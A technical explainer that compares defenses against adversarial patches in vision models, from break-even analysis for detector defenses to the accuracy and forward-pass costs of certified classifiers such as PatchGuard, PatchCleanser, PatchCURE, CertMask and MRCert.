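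Differences in the images probably explain some of the rest. On INRIA-Person alone, Lin and colleagues measured a loss of 1.0 point for YOLOv3. On the benchmark, which has a large share of COCO images, the same detector lost 2.97 points. Thresholds that suit one collection of images may also cause too much masking in another.

NutNet's running time also differs. It took 71 ms alone in the benchmark, but 32 ms together with a detector in Lin and colleagues' tests.

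### How common must attacks be?

A simple calculation combines the clean loss with the gain under attack. Let q be the share of frames that contain a patch, c the clean AP that a defense loses, and g the AP that it gains on patched frames. The defense costs c on a share 1 − q of the frames and gains g on a share q, so it pays when

q · g > (1 − q) · c, or q > c / (c + g).

NutNet, for example, has c = 92.70 − 89.41 = 3.29 and g = 76.53 − 30.74 = 45.79, so its break-even share is 3.29 / 49.08, or 6.7%.

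| Defense | Clean loss c | Gain under attack g | Break-even share of frames | Equivalent per day of video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAPGuard | 0.02 | 45.20 | 0.04% | 38 seconds |
| PAD | 1.29 | 45.38 | 2.8% | 40 minutes |
| NutNet | 3.29 | 45.79 | 6.7% | 1.6 hours |
| LGS | 6.06 | 40.84 | 13% | 3.1 hours |
| DIFFender | 6.15 | 25.49 | 19% | 4.7 hours |

Few cameras are likely to see an adversarial patch for an hour and a half every day. By this measure, NutNet, PAD and LGS would do more harm than good in ordinary use, while NAPGuard would be worth running even if attacks were rare. NAPGuard's exact figure means little because its entire loss in clean accuracy comes from a 0.13-point drop on one detector.

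SAC has no measured clean loss, so it does better than no defense if any frames contain a patch, although its AP under attack is only 60.88. The formula compares a defense with no defense, so it does not show which defense is best. To compare two defenses, c becomes the difference in their clean AP and g the difference in their AP under attack. NutNet does better than NAPGuard only if more than about 85% of frames contain a patch, while NAPGuard does better than SAC above about 0.13%.

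The gains in the table may be too large. The five attacks with individual results have an average undefended AP of 51.9, far above the 30.74 in the main table. Even if the other three hiding attacks reduced AP to zero, the average over all eight would be 32.4, still above the reported score. For NutNet, PAD, NAPGuard and SAC, however, the averages over the same five attacks are within 0.6 points of those in the main table. The undefended score is therefore probably an average over a harder set of attacks than the defended scores. If only the gains from those five attacks are counted, the break-even share rises to about 5% for PAD and 12% for NutNet, and stays below 0.1% for NAPGuard.

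The type of patch matters even more. Against the two dog pictures, the break-even share is 0.4% for NAPGuard, 10% for PAD and 28% for NutNet. DIFFender never breaks even, because on average it lowers AP against these two patches.

The calculation also approximates AP on a mixture of clean and patched frames as a weighted average of the two scores, although AP actually comes from a single ranking of all reported boxes. It assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defense. If an adaptive attack halved NutNet's gain, the defense's break-even share would rise from 6.7% to nearly 13%.

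The most important assumption is that all errors are equally serious. It may not matter if a surveillance camera misses a passerby for a few frames, but if it misses an intruder with a patch, it has failed at its main task. If a point of AP under attack is worth w times as much as a point on clean images, the condition becomes q > c / (c + w · g). With w = 100, NutNet's break-even share falls to 0.07%, or about one minute of video per day.

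## Why do certified classifiers need so many forward passes?

Unlike the defenses compared so far, a certified classifier comes with a proof, which must cover every allowed patch at every position. The first certified defense, from 2020, tracked the possible range of every internal value in the network. Metzen and Yatsura (2021) note in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* that this defense needs a separate forward pass for each patch position. It was also inaccurate and required too much computation to use on ImageNet.

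Later defenses don't check positions one by one. Some restrict how much of the network a patch can influence, which takes a single pass but lowers clean accuracy. Others classify many partial views of the image and compare the results. The most accurate of these, PatchCleanser, loses about one percentage point of clean accuracy on ImageNet but takes about 60 times as long as the undefended model.

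### Limiting how many features a patch can reach

A convolutional network turns an image into a grid of features, each computed from a region of the image called its receptive field. In ResNet-50 this region is 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the image, so a patch can influence features far from it. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) attacked ResNet-50 with patches that covered 3% of each image. The share of features that pointed to a wrong class rose from 59.9% to 84.4%, and the network misclassified 99.9% of the images.

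Their defense, PatchGuard, uses BagNet-17, a variant of ResNet-50 with smaller filters, in which each feature depends on only 17 by 17 pixels. Along each axis, a patch can then reach at most

w = ⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

features, where p is the width of the patch, r the width of the receptive field, s the distance in pixels between neighboring receptive fields, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. To overlap a 32-pixel patch, a 17-pixel field has to start at most 16 pixels before the patch and no later than the patch's last pixel. That allows 32 + 17 − 1 = 48 starting points. BagNet-17 has a field at every eighth pixel, so at most 48 / 8 = 6 fields overlap the patch. In two dimensions, the patch can corrupt at most 6 × 6 = 36 of the 26 × 26 = 676 features, or about 5%.

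These 36 features can still change the prediction if the network averages all 676, because the attacker can make their values extremely large. Clipped BagNet, another defense from 2020, prevents this by squeezing every class score into the range from −1 to 1. Each corrupted feature can then add at most 2 to a wrong class's lead over the correct one, and all 36 together can add at most 72. The defense can certify an image if the correct class leads by more than 72 on the remaining features.

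Metzen and Yatsura's BagCert has each feature vote yes or no on every class. A corrupted feature can favor a wrong class by at most one vote, so the correct class must only lead by more than the number of corrupted features. BagCert checks this separately for each patch position. A simpler test that compares the overall lead with twice the largest possible number of corrupted votes certified 18.9% of ImageNet images, while the separate checks certified 22.9%.

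PatchGuard deletes suspicious features instead of limiting their values. For each class, it sets negative scores to zero, finds the 6-by-6 window with the highest total, deletes that window and adds up the rest. If an attacker creates a very high score for "toaster" in the features the patch can reach, PatchGuard deletes either those features or a window with an even higher total. Either way, it removes at least as much as the attacker added, so the final total for "toaster" can't exceed what the features beyond the patch's reach contribute.

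The certificate is calculated for a worst case in which the attacker erases all evidence for the correct class in the patch's window, and PatchGuard then deletes the remaining window with the most evidence for that class. If the correct class still has the highest total evidence for every possible patch position, no patch of that size can change the answer.

PatchGuard's added computation is arithmetic on a small grid. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, PatchGuard took 16.6 ms per image, compared with 12.1 ms for BagNet-17 alone. It deletes a window for every class in every image, so its false alarm rate is effectively 100%. Even so, turning the deletion off raised clean accuracy on ImageNette by only 0.5 points.

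The small receptive field reduces clean accuracy much more. A region of 17 by 17 pixels may show an ear or some fur, but not how the parts of an animal fit together. On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 76.1% for ResNet-50, 56.5% for BagNet-17 and 54.6% for PatchGuard. Switching from ResNet-50 to BagNet-17 thus accounts for 19.6 of the 21.5 percentage points lost.

Larger receptive fields recover some accuracy but let the patch affect more features. Xiang and colleagues later retrained these networks to compare them with PatchCURE, their own faster certified defense. Widening the field from 17 to 45 pixels raised PatchGuard's clean accuracy from 60.4% to 67.9% but lowered its certified robust accuracy from 27.6% to 16.0%.

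### Voting on strips of the image

Derandomized smoothing, also from 2020, gets its votes by running an ordinary network on one part of the image at a time. It blanks out everything except a narrow vertical strip, classifies what is left, moves the strip by one pixel and repeats. The final prediction is the class with the most votes.

The bound on corrupted features also limits the number of corrupted votes. With one 25-pixel-wide strip for each column of pixels, a 32-pixel patch appears in at most 32 + 25 − 1 = 56 of the 224 strips. In the worst case, all 56 votes move from the correct class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 112, so the winner needs a lead of more than 112 votes, half of the total.

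This method is inaccurate because each vote depends on a narrow strip of the image, and slow because each vote requires its own forward pass. Xiang and colleagues measured 920.9 billion operations per image, about 225 times as many as ResNet-50 needs, which is consistent with one pass per column.

Vertical strips also protect poorly against wide, flat patches. Metzen and Yatsura found that a patch 24 pixels wide and one pixel high reduced certified robust accuracy almost to zero on CIFAR-10's 32-by-32-pixel images, since nearly every strip contains part of the patch. Small square views avoid this weakness, but each image has many more of them. Certifying 10,000 images took 788 seconds with square views and 28 seconds with strips. BagCert, which gets all its votes from one pass, took 43 seconds.

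Smoothed ViT, ECViT and ViP apply the same voting to vision transformers, which work better when parts of an image are missing. A transformer divides the image into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, and Smoothed ViT skips the blank ones to save computation. On ImageNet, the most robust versions of these defenses have clean accuracies of 73% to 79%, compared with 44% for the original method.

Many of the votes are nearly redundant. The most robust version of ViP uses 3,938 billion operations per image, as many as 224 full passes of ViT-B. A faster version uses 404 billion, or 23 passes, which suggests it uses one strip for every ten columns. It needs about a tenth of the computation, yet clean accuracy drops only from 75.8% to 75.3%, and certified robust accuracy from 40.4% to 38.3%.

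### PatchCleanser's two rounds of masks

A strip hides most of the image. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, hide only a small square at a time, so an ordinary classifier can usually still recognize the object. Their defense starts from a set of square masks, placed so that any patch of the stated size lies completely under at least one of them. For an image of width n, a patch of width p and k masks along each axis, the distance s between masks and the mask width m are

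s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉ and m = p + s − 1.

With n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6, the stride is s = ⌈193 / 6⌉ = 33 and the mask width is m = 32 + 33 − 1 = 64. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160 along each axis, with the last one moved back to end at the image edge. A patch that starts at pixel 32 or earlier fits under the first mask, one that starts at pixels 33 to 65 fits under the second, and so on. The six positions on each axis give 36 masks, each hiding about 8% of the image, and together they cover all 37,249 patch positions.

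In the first round, PatchCleanser applies each mask separately and classifies the 36 resulting images. If all the predictions agree, it returns that label and stops.

Suppose a photograph shows a banana, and a patch makes the classifier answer "toaster". Most of PatchCleanser's masks leave the patch visible, so the classifier still answers "toaster", but at least one mask hides the patch completely, and the classifier answers "banana". The majority answer is wrong here, but PatchCleanser can't just use a minority answer either, because the classifier might answer "lemon" when a mask covers half the patch.

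The second round tests the masks whose labels differ from the majority label. For each one, PatchCleanser leaves the mask in place, adds each of the 36 masks in turn and classifies each resulting image. If all 36 images get the same label as before, PatchCleanser returns that label. Otherwise it rejects the label and moves on to the next mask. If it rejects them all, it returns the majority label.

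The mask that gave "banana" already hides the patch, so adding a second mask only covers a little more of an ordinary photograph and the answer stays "banana". When a second mask is added to the one that gave "lemon", one of the possible positions hides the patch completely and the answer changes to "banana", so PatchCleanser rejects "lemon".

### Why the certificate holds

The proof has one condition, called two-mask correctness: on the clean image, the classifier must give the correct label under every pair of masks, including pairs of identical masks. Let A be a mask that completely hides the attacker's patch. With A in place, the patched image is identical to the clean one, so every prediction that involves A is correct. PatchCleanser could return a wrong label in only three ways, and A rules out each of them:

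- All 36 first-round predictions agree on a wrong label. This can't happen, because A gives the correct label.
- A dissenting mask B gives a wrong label, and all its second-round predictions repeat it. This can't happen, because A and B together give the correct label.
- The majority label is wrong, and PatchCleanser rejects every dissenting label. This can't happen, because A is then a dissenting mask and all its second-round predictions are correct.

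Developers can check the condition without simulating any attack, but they need the correct label, so they run the check on a labeled test set to measure certified robust accuracy. A camera in use runs only the two rounds of masks and, without the correct label, can't check whether the current frame meets the condition.

An image that fails the check may still be robust. In a test on 1,000 ImageNet images, PatchCleanser had a certified robust accuracy of 63.6%. An attack designed against the undefended classifier reduced PatchCleanser's accuracy to 69.9%, so its accuracy against the best possible attacker lies between these two figures.

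### Counting the passes

Certification with PatchCleanser's 36 masks may need 666 passes, one for each single mask and one for each of the 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 pairs. In normal operation, PatchCleanser uses 36 passes if all the single-mask predictions agree, and up to 36 more for each mask whose prediction differs from the most common one. In the worst case, 35 predictions differ and the total is 36 + 35 × 36 = 1,296 passes. Storing the results so that no pair is classified twice reduces the maximum to 666.

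PatchCleanser with ViT-B used 1,205 billion operations per clean image in the PatchCURE tests, about 68 times the 17.6 billion that ViT-B uses alone. That ratio fits 36 passes in the first round and an average of about 32 in the second, or slightly less than one dissenting mask per image. The 61.1% of test images that meet the certification condition always stop after 36 passes. If the operation count reflects the same mix of images, the other 38.9% need about 120 passes on average.

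An attacker could exploit this difference to slow the system down by finding a patch that produces many labels under different masks. At the measured rate of about 7 ms per pass, 1,296 passes would take almost nine seconds.

Xiang and colleagues also describe a variant of PatchCleanser with a much lower maximum number of passes. It picks two masks whose labels disagree, applies both to the image and keeps the one whose label matches the new prediction. Each comparison eliminates a mask, so the variant needs at most 36 + 35 = 71 passes. Under two-mask correctness, a mask that hides the patch is never eliminated, so certified robust accuracy stays the same. Clean accuracy is lower because the variant can return a dissenting label with a single matching prediction, whereas the original method requires 36.

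*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defense with no second round. It arranges the masks so that at least k of them hide any given patch. If the predictions disagree, it returns a label that appears exactly k times. Lyu and colleagues claim up to 13.4 points more certified robust accuracy than PatchCleanser. However, their rule seems to have a gap. Even if k masks hide the patch, it could fool the classifier under exactly k others and leave the remaining predictions correct, which would make the wrong label appear k times.

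One round of masking is enough if the system only has to raise an alarm. Minority Reports, an earlier masking defense, raises one whenever the predictions disagree. With PatchCleanser's masks, it reached a certified robust accuracy of 74.3% on ImageNet, with alarms counted as successes. An attacker can trigger the alarm on every frame, which leaves a driverless car without a usable prediction.

### Fewer masks and other patches

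Using fewer masks saves passes, but each mask has to be larger. With two masks per axis, each is 128 pixels wide and hides a third of the image, and two together can hide nearly two-thirds. In the original PatchCleanser tests, reducing the number of masks from 36 to 4 cut the time per image from 672.4 to 78.8 ms. Clean accuracy fell only from 83.8% to 82.7%, but certified robust accuracy fell from 62.2% to 44.3%.

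The guarantee covers only the patch shapes and sizes the developers planned for. To cover any rectangular patch of up to 1% of the image, from a thin line to a square, PatchCleanser needs masks based on six shapes. With up to six positions per axis, that makes 156 masks instead of 36. On 500 ImageNet images, certified robust accuracy was 49.8% against all these rectangles, compared with 68.2% against squares alone.

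Defending against two patches takes more passes than defending against one, because the first round has to try every pair of masks. With 36 masks, it would take 666 passes instead of 36. Certified robust accuracy was also lower, at 45.8% against two patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against one patch of 2%.

### When the mask hides what matters

PatchCleanser relies on an object remaining recognizable with two squares missing. This often fails for traffic signs, as *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) shows with German signs. With a normally trained ResNet-50 and 36 masks, PatchCleanser certified only 4.8% of the test images. A smaller network misclassified about 3% of images under masks near the border but 50% to 59% under the four central masks, because the digits on a speed-limit sign are in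 the middle. No speed-limit signs were certified with this network.

Saxena and colleagues then trained the classifiers on images hidden by random pairs of PatchCleanser's masks, with extra weight on the center. This raised ResNet-50's certified robust accuracy to 60.0% without adding any passes at inference. It also raised accuracy under ordinary patches, which were designed against the undefended classifier. With normal training, PatchCleanser had lowered accuracy on these patches from 76.6% to 74.6%, but with the new training it was 85.7%.

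Clean accuracy fell more than it did on ImageNet. The normally trained ResNet-50 classified 99.2% of clean signs correctly without a defense, compared with 93.7% for the retrained network with PatchCleanser, which therefore made about eight times as many errors.

Training with masks also helps on ImageNet, though less. In PatchCleanser, training on images with two randomly placed squares hidden raised certified robust accuracy from 41.6% to 53.0% for a ResNet and from 59.4% to 62.1% for a vision transformer.

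### Measured costs on ImageNet

For the PatchCURE paper, Xiang and colleagues measured the speed of these defenses on the same workstation GPU. The certified figures are for one square patch covering 2% of the image. The accuracies of ECViT, ViP and BagCert come from their original papers, because their developers had not released the code.

| Defense | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified robust accuracy (%) | Throughput (images/s) | Latency (ms) | GPU memory (MB) |
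|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ViT-B) | 83.7 | 0 | 191.7 | 7.5 | 361 |
| PatchCleanser, most robust | 82.5 | 61.1 | 2.1 | 460.6 | 2,303 |
| PatchCleanser, faster | 82.0 | 55.1 | 12.5 | 82.7 | 647 |
| ECViT | 78.6 | 41.7 | 2.3 | 1,593.9 | 345 |
| ViP, most robust | 75.8 | 40.4 | 0.8 | 1,637.2 | 364 |
| ViP, faster | 75.3 | 38.3 | 7.7 | 174.2 | 364 |
| Smoothed ViT, most robust | 73.2 | 38.2 | 0.8 | 1,577.1 | 345 |
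| Smoothed ViT, faster | 67.3 | 33.0 | 20.5 | 177.3 | 343 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6 | 26.0 | 177.4 | 11.5 | 312 |
| BagCert | 45.3 | 22.7 | 181.4 | 11.6 | 311 |
| Derandomized smoothing | 44.4 | 14.0 | 1.5 | 2,476.8 | 259 |
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5 | 7.1 | 181.5 | 11.6 | 312 |

PatchCleanser's certified robust accuracy, meaning its accuracy under the worst possible patch, is higher than the clean accuracy of PatchGuard, BagCert or Clipped BagNet. Its faster version uses 216 billion operations, or about 12 passes, which probably means nine masks instead of 36. This version loses another half point of clean accuracy and 6 points of certified robust accuracy, but takes less than a fifth of the time.

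The most robust version of PatchCleanser is 61 times slower than ViT-B by latency and 91 times slower by throughput. The throughput gap is larger because ViT-B gains a lot from processing four images together, while PatchCleanser already keeps the GPU busy with masked copies of a single image. Holding many copies at once also explains most of its memory use.

PatchGuard, BagCert and Clipped BagNet run almost as fast as undefended networks of the same design. Undefended BagNet-17 has a latency of 11.3 ms, compared with 11.5 ms for PatchGuard. Their accuracy is low partly because they used older training methods. A newer training recipe raised undefended BagNet-17's clean accuracy from 56.5% to 67.3%, still well below the 80.1% of a ResNet-50 trained the same way.

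Running PatchCleanser on more GPUs would reduce its latency because the 36 first-round passes are independent of one another. But the second round can't start until the first has finished, and adding GPUs doesn't reduce the total computation.

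## Can certified classifiers be made fast?

PatchCleanser is slow because it runs the whole network on every masked copy of the image. PatchCURE, published by Xiang and colleagues at USENIX Security 2024, avoids much of this repetition by running the network's early layers once, masking the resulting features instead of the image, and repeating only the remaining layers for each mask. Its fastest version processes almost as many images per second as an undefended vision transformer but certifies far fewer images than PatchCleanser. CertMask, published at AAAI 2026, claims higher accuracy and less computation than PatchCleanser, but both its guarantee and its speed are doubtful.

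### Running the early layers once

Masking features only works if the patch has affected few of them. ViT-B divides an image into a 14 by 14 grid of blocks and computes a set of features, called a token, for each block. Attention in every layer updates each token using information from all the others, so a patch can influence all 196 tokens after one layer.

PatchCURE therefore restricts attention in the early layers to groups of neighboring tokens. Xiang and colleagues tried three kinds of group. The numbers in the last two columns follow from the PatchGuard formula for a 32-pixel patch.

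| Group | Size in pixels | Groups in the image | Groups a patch can touch | Masks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide strip | 32 × 224 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Narrow strip | 16 × 224 | 14 | 3 | 12 |
| Square block | 32 × 32 | 49 | 4 | 36 |

A 32-pixel patch can overlap at most two of the wide strips. Each mask therefore hides two adjacent strips out of seven, so there are six possible mask positions.

PatchCURE applies double masking to the tokens after the early layers. The remaining layers use ordinary attention, so they can combine information from distant parts of the image. PatchCleanser's proof also applies here, because at least one mask hides all the tokens the patch could have influenced, and the other tokens are the same as for the clean image.

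PatchCleanser works with any existing classifier, whereas PatchCURE needs one trained with restricted attention. Xiang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained transformer while hiding random parts of its features.

### Where to split the network

ViT-B has 12 attention layers, and developers can choose how many of them to run only once. The table shows results on ImageNet for a patch covering 2% of the image. Undefended ViT-B has a clean accuracy of 83.7% and processes 191.7 images per second, with a latency of 7.5 ms.

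| Groups | Layers run once | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified robust accuracy (%) | Throughput (images/s) | Latency (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide strips | 12 | 78.3 | 44.2 | 189.9 | 10.3 |
| Wide strips | 11 | 79.1 | 45.9 | 109.0 | 13.8 |
| Wide strips | 9 | 80.0 | 46.7 | 58.4 | 21.1 |
| Wide strips | 6 | 81.8 | 47.5 | 34.4 | 32.4 |
| Wide strips | 0 | 82.2 | 47.8 | 19.7 | 54.3 |
| Narrow strips | 12 | 76.3 | 47.1 | 182.0 | 9.8 |
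| Narrow strips | 0 | 82.5 | 53.8 | 8.3 | 117.2 |
| Square blocks | 12 | 71.3 | 46.8 | 158.1 | 9.7 |
| Square blocks | 0 | 82.5 | 61.6 | 2.0 | 433.3 |

With no layers run once, PatchCURE is essentially PatchCleanser, and the groups only determine the shape of the masks.

The fastest version, with wide strips and all 12 layers run once, loses 5.4 points of clean accuracy compared with undefended ViT-B, which means about a third more errors on ordinary images. The share of images it certifies is also 17.4 points lower than the slowest version's. Restricted attention accounts for 4.3 points of the clean loss, since the same network without masking reaches 79.4% clean accuracy. Double masking accounts for the other 1.1 points.

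Moving the split mainly affects clean accuracy and speed. With wide strips, going from 12 shared layers to none raises clean accuracy by 3.9 points and certified robust accuracy by 3.6, but cuts throughput by 90%. With no shared layers, switching from wide strips to square blocks adds 13.8 points of certified robust accuracy but only 0.3 of clean accuracy, probably because the masks hide less of the image. A mask over two wide strips hides 29% of the image, and two such masks can hide 57%, while a mask over four square blocks hides 8%.

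Square blocks lose this advantage when all 12 layers use them. The network then combines information from different 32-pixel blocks only at the end, and clean accuracy falls to 71.3%.

A larger network is another way to regain accuracy. ViT-L, which has 24 attention layers, reached 80.3% clean and 47.7% certified robust accuracy with wide strips and all its layers run once. ViT-B with nine shared layers was about as accurate and ran at the same speed, but used less than half as much GPU memory.

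Double masking also works better on a fast network than PatchGuard's method does. Xiang and colleagues ran both on the same transformer with wide strips. PatchGuard had a clean accuracy of 76.9%, certified 23.1% of images, and processed 193.4 images per second. PatchCURE, which uses double masking, certified nearly twice as many images and was only 2% slower.

Another advantage of the fastest version is that an attacker can hardly slow it down. It repeats only an average over the tokens and one small classification layer, so even a full second round adds almost no computation. The version with six shared layers runs its other six layers six times if all predictions agree but up to 21 times if they don't, even when the program never repeats a combination of masks. The throughput figures come from clean images, so the version with six shared layers could be about three times slower under attack.

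Certified accuracy also depends on the type of image. With wide strips and six shared layers, PatchCURE certified 70.3% of images in CIFAR-10, which contains photos of animals and vehicles, but only 33.8% in SVHN, which contains photos of house numbers. Clean accuracy was above 95% on both. A strip can easily hide a whole digit, so SVHN probably has the same problem as the speed-limit signs that PatchCleanser could not certify.

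### Larger patches and two patches

Xiang and colleagues tested patches of up to 192 by 192 pixels. The fastest version lost certified robust accuracy most quickly as the patch grew. Versions with square blocks lost it more slowly, and PatchCleanser did best. The fast versions still certified more images than Smoothed ViT at nearly every patch size.

The strips limit how large a patch the defense can certify against. A patch 66 pixels wide can touch four of the seven wide strips, so each mask has to hide four. The leftmost and rightmost masks together then cover the whole image, leaving the network nothing to classify. The certificate therefore fails for almost every image once the patch covers about 9% of the area. With square blocks, two masks for the same patch leave at least 18 of the 49 blocks visible.

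Wide strips can't protect against two patches either, because certification then involves four masks at once, and four masks of two strips each can hide all seven strips. With square blocks and all layers run once, PatchCURE certified 34.9% of images against two 32-pixel patches, compared with 46.8% against one.

### Certificates that only raise an alarm

Minority Reports, the one-round defense that raises an alarm whenever masked predictions disagree, can certify an image that is classified correctly under every mask. If an attacker adds a patch, the mask that hides it still gives the correct label, so the predictions can't all agree on a wrong one.

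Xiang and colleagues combined this rule with PatchCURE. The fastest version certified 64.7% of ImageNet images at 196.8 images per second, compared with 74.3% at 2.5 images per second for the same rule on an ordinary ViT-B. The fastest version's clean accuracy was also 64.7%, because both measures require all masked predictions to agree on the correct label. With double masking, the same network certified 20.5 points fewer images, but its clean accuracy was 78.3%, or 13.6 points higher. The alarm-only version's lower clean accuracy is mostly due to false alarms.

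Other rules accept more false alarms to certify more images, or the reverse. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared three of them on the same vision transformer. PatchGuard++ counts a disagreement only if the network's confidence in the differing label is above a threshold. HiCert, Zhou and colleagues' own defense, raises an alarm at every disagreement and also whenever a masked prediction agrees but has low confidence.

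The low-confidence alarm lets HiCert certify images that the network misclassifies under some masks. Suppose the network classifies a banana as a lemon when a mask hides part of it. An attacker can put the patch under that mask and make the network predict "lemon" in every other view too, so all the views agree. But the attacker can't change the view that hides the patch. If the network's confidence in "lemon" was low in that view of the clean image, it is still low after the attack, and HiCert raises an alarm.

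| Alarm rule | Clean images answered correctly without an alarm (%) | Certified robust accuracy, alarms counted as successes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++, threshold 0.8 | 82.0 | 42.4 |
| PatchGuard++, threshold 0.5 | 77.9 | 61.4 |
| Any disagreement | 69.3 | 69.3 |
| HiCert, threshold 0.5 | 61.4 | 77.9 |
| HiCert, threshold 0.8 | 42.4 | 82.0 |

The classifier alone labels 82.5% of clean images correctly. With the threshold at 0.8, HiCert certifies nearly all of these, but it raises an alarm on 48.6% of them when there is no patch, compared with 16.0% for the plain disagreement rule. HiCert's certified figure thus includes many images that always cause an alarm, and a threshold of 1 would certify everything by always raising an alarm. Even a false alarm rate of 16% would be hard to accept on a camera that rarely encounters a patch.

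### How many masks CertMask needs

CertMask also uses a single round of masks but always returns a label. On ImageNet, with a patch covering 2% of the image, Lyu and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 84.5% and a certified robust accuracy of 75.5%, compared with 83.9% and 62.1% for PatchCleanser. They describe CertMask as much more efficient because it needs a number of forward passes proportional to the number of masks, n, while PatchCleanser's can grow with n².

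That comparison leaves out how large n is. In the main tests, k, the number of masks that completely hide any given patch, is 6 (three overlapping masks horizontally and two vertically). For an image of width L, a patch of width p and masks of width M, the formula for the number of masks is

⌈3L / (M − p)⌉ × ⌈2L / (M − p)⌉.

The reported setting uses 48-pixel masks for a 32-pixel patch, so M − p is 16 pixels. The formula gives ⌈672 / 16⌉ × ⌈448 / 16⌉ = 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, each of which needs a forward pass. PatchCleanser uses 36 passes in its first round, about 68 on average, and at most 666 if it stores its results. CertMask needs more passes in this setting than that maximum.

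Lyu and colleagues report no measured running times in the published paper or the appendix of the extended version. On the GPU used for the PatchCURE tests, ViT-B processes about 200 images per second in large batches, so 1,176 passes would take almost six seconds, compared with about half a second for PatchCleanser.

Larger masks would reduce the number of passes. With 120-pixel masks, the formula gives 48 passes for a 32-pixel patch. But Lyu and colleagues found that certified robust accuracy fell from 76% with 40-pixel masks to 62% with 120-pixel masks, which removes most of the reported advantage over PatchCleanser.

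Hiding each patch once instead of six times would also save computation, since 196 masks would be enough. In tests with a 3% patch, this change lowered clean accuracy from 84.5% to 82.0% and raised certified robust accuracy from 74.0% to 78.6%.

### Does CertMask's decision rule work?

When the masked predictions disagree, CertMask returns the class that appears exactly k times or, if there is none, the most common class. The idea is that the k predictions made with the patch hidden are all correct, while the patch controls the rest.

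Consider the photograph of a banana with a "toaster" patch. Six of the 1,176 masked views hide the patch and give "banana". The patch is at least partly visible in the other 1,170, and the outcome depends on what the network answers there:

- If all 1,170 give "toaster", then "banana" appears exactly six times and CertMask returns the correct label.
- If one of them gives "banana", the correct label appears seven times. No class appears exactly six times, so CertMask returns the most common label, "toaster".
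- If six of them give "lemon" and the rest "toaster", both "banana" and "lemon" appear exactly six times, and the rule doesn't determine which to return.

Even a simple attack could cause the failure with one extra "banana". Neighboring masks are only about 5 pixels apart horizontally and 8 vertically, so several masks hide nearly all of the patch. The network will probably label some of these views correctly, and those few correct labels could be enough for the patch to defeat CertMask.

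An example shows that tests on clean images can't rule this out. Suppose a classifier labels every image correctly under every mask, unless more than a fifth of one particular printed pattern is visible, in which case it answers "toaster". When an attacker adds the pattern to the banana photograph as a 32-pixel patch, at least ten of CertMask's masks hide four-fifths of it or more, and the classifier answers "banana" for those views. It answers "toaster" for more than a thousand others, so CertMask returns "toaster". PatchCleanser would return "banana", because its second round confirms a label from a mask that hides enough of the pattern.

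In the appendix, Lyu and colleagues prove when a mask completely covers a patch, how many masks are needed to cover every position, and how close one of their layouts comes to the minimum. These proofs all concern coverage, and none shows that the decision rule picks the correct label from the masked predictions.

Xiang and colleagues gave PatchCleanser a second round because one round can't reliably distinguish the patch-free view from views the attacker controls. Derandomized smoothing can use a single round only because the patch appears in a limited share of its views. In CertMask, the patch is at least partly visible in all but six of the 1,176 views.

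The coverage proof would be enough if CertMask raised an alarm whenever predictions disagreed. CertMask's certified accuracy of 75.5% is close to the 69% to 75% that alarm-only defenses certify for the same patch size, and far above the 61.6% of the most robust PatchCURE version. The figure may therefore include images that get the correct label under each mask applied alone, which is enough for an alarm-only certificate but doesn't guarantee that CertMask returns the right label.

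### Certifying an image that may already have a patch

Certified robust accuracy is measured on a labeled test set, so an operator can't use it to judge whether the label for the current image is trustworthy. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a defense that certifies individual images in use, including images that already contain a patch.

PatchCleanser's check can't do this, even if it uses the predicted label instead of the true one. If a patch has changed the prediction and the clean image would have passed the check, the mask that hides the patch restores the original label. That label differs from the unmasked prediction, so the patched image always fails.

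MRCert assumes that the current image contains at most one patch of a stated size. The clean original therefore differs from it in only one patch-sized region. If the defense returns the same label for every image that differs from the current one in such a region, it must also return that label for the clean original. But the current image may already have a patch, so some of those other images have two. The defense therefore needs four masks at once, two to hide both patches and, as in PatchCleanser, two more to check that the result is stable.

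MRCert returns a label by trying these steps in order:

1. If no pair of masks changes the network's prediction, return that prediction.
2. Otherwise, look for a mask whose label stays the same when any two further masks are added, and return its label.
3. If there is none, look for a pair of masks whose label stays the same when any two further masks are added, and return its label.
4. If that also fails, return the original prediction.

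MRCert certifies a label from step 1 if the label also stays the same under every combination of three masks. It certifies a label from step 2 if, for at least one mask, the label predicted with that mask stays the same when any three further masks are added. It never certifies labels from the last two steps.

In the banana example, a mask over the patch gives "banana". MRCert certifies that label if the answer remains "banana" whichever three masks it adds. A second patch elsewhere could not have changed the label, because one of the added masks would hide that patch and the other two would confirm the answer.

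Zhou and colleagues compared MRCert with PatchCURE on ImageNet, using narrow strips and six shared layers for both. The last column gives the share of clean images for which the defense is guaranteed to return both the correct label and a certificate after an attacker adds any one patch.

| Defense and patch width | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified while clean (%) | Certified after any patch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
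| PatchCURE, 16 pixels | 81.6 | 63.5 | 0 |
| MRCert, 16 pixels | 81.3 | 57.8 | 38.7 |
| PatchCURE, 32 pixels | 81.4 | 53.4 | 0 |
| MRCert, 32 pixels | 81.3 | 39.5 | 15.6 |

MRCert's clean accuracy is almost as high as PatchCURE's, but the extra masks make images harder to certify. A voting defense that Zhou and colleagues adapted to the same task had a clean accuracy of only 71.4%. It certified 30.5% of images against any 16-pixel patch and 12.1% against any 32-pixel patch.

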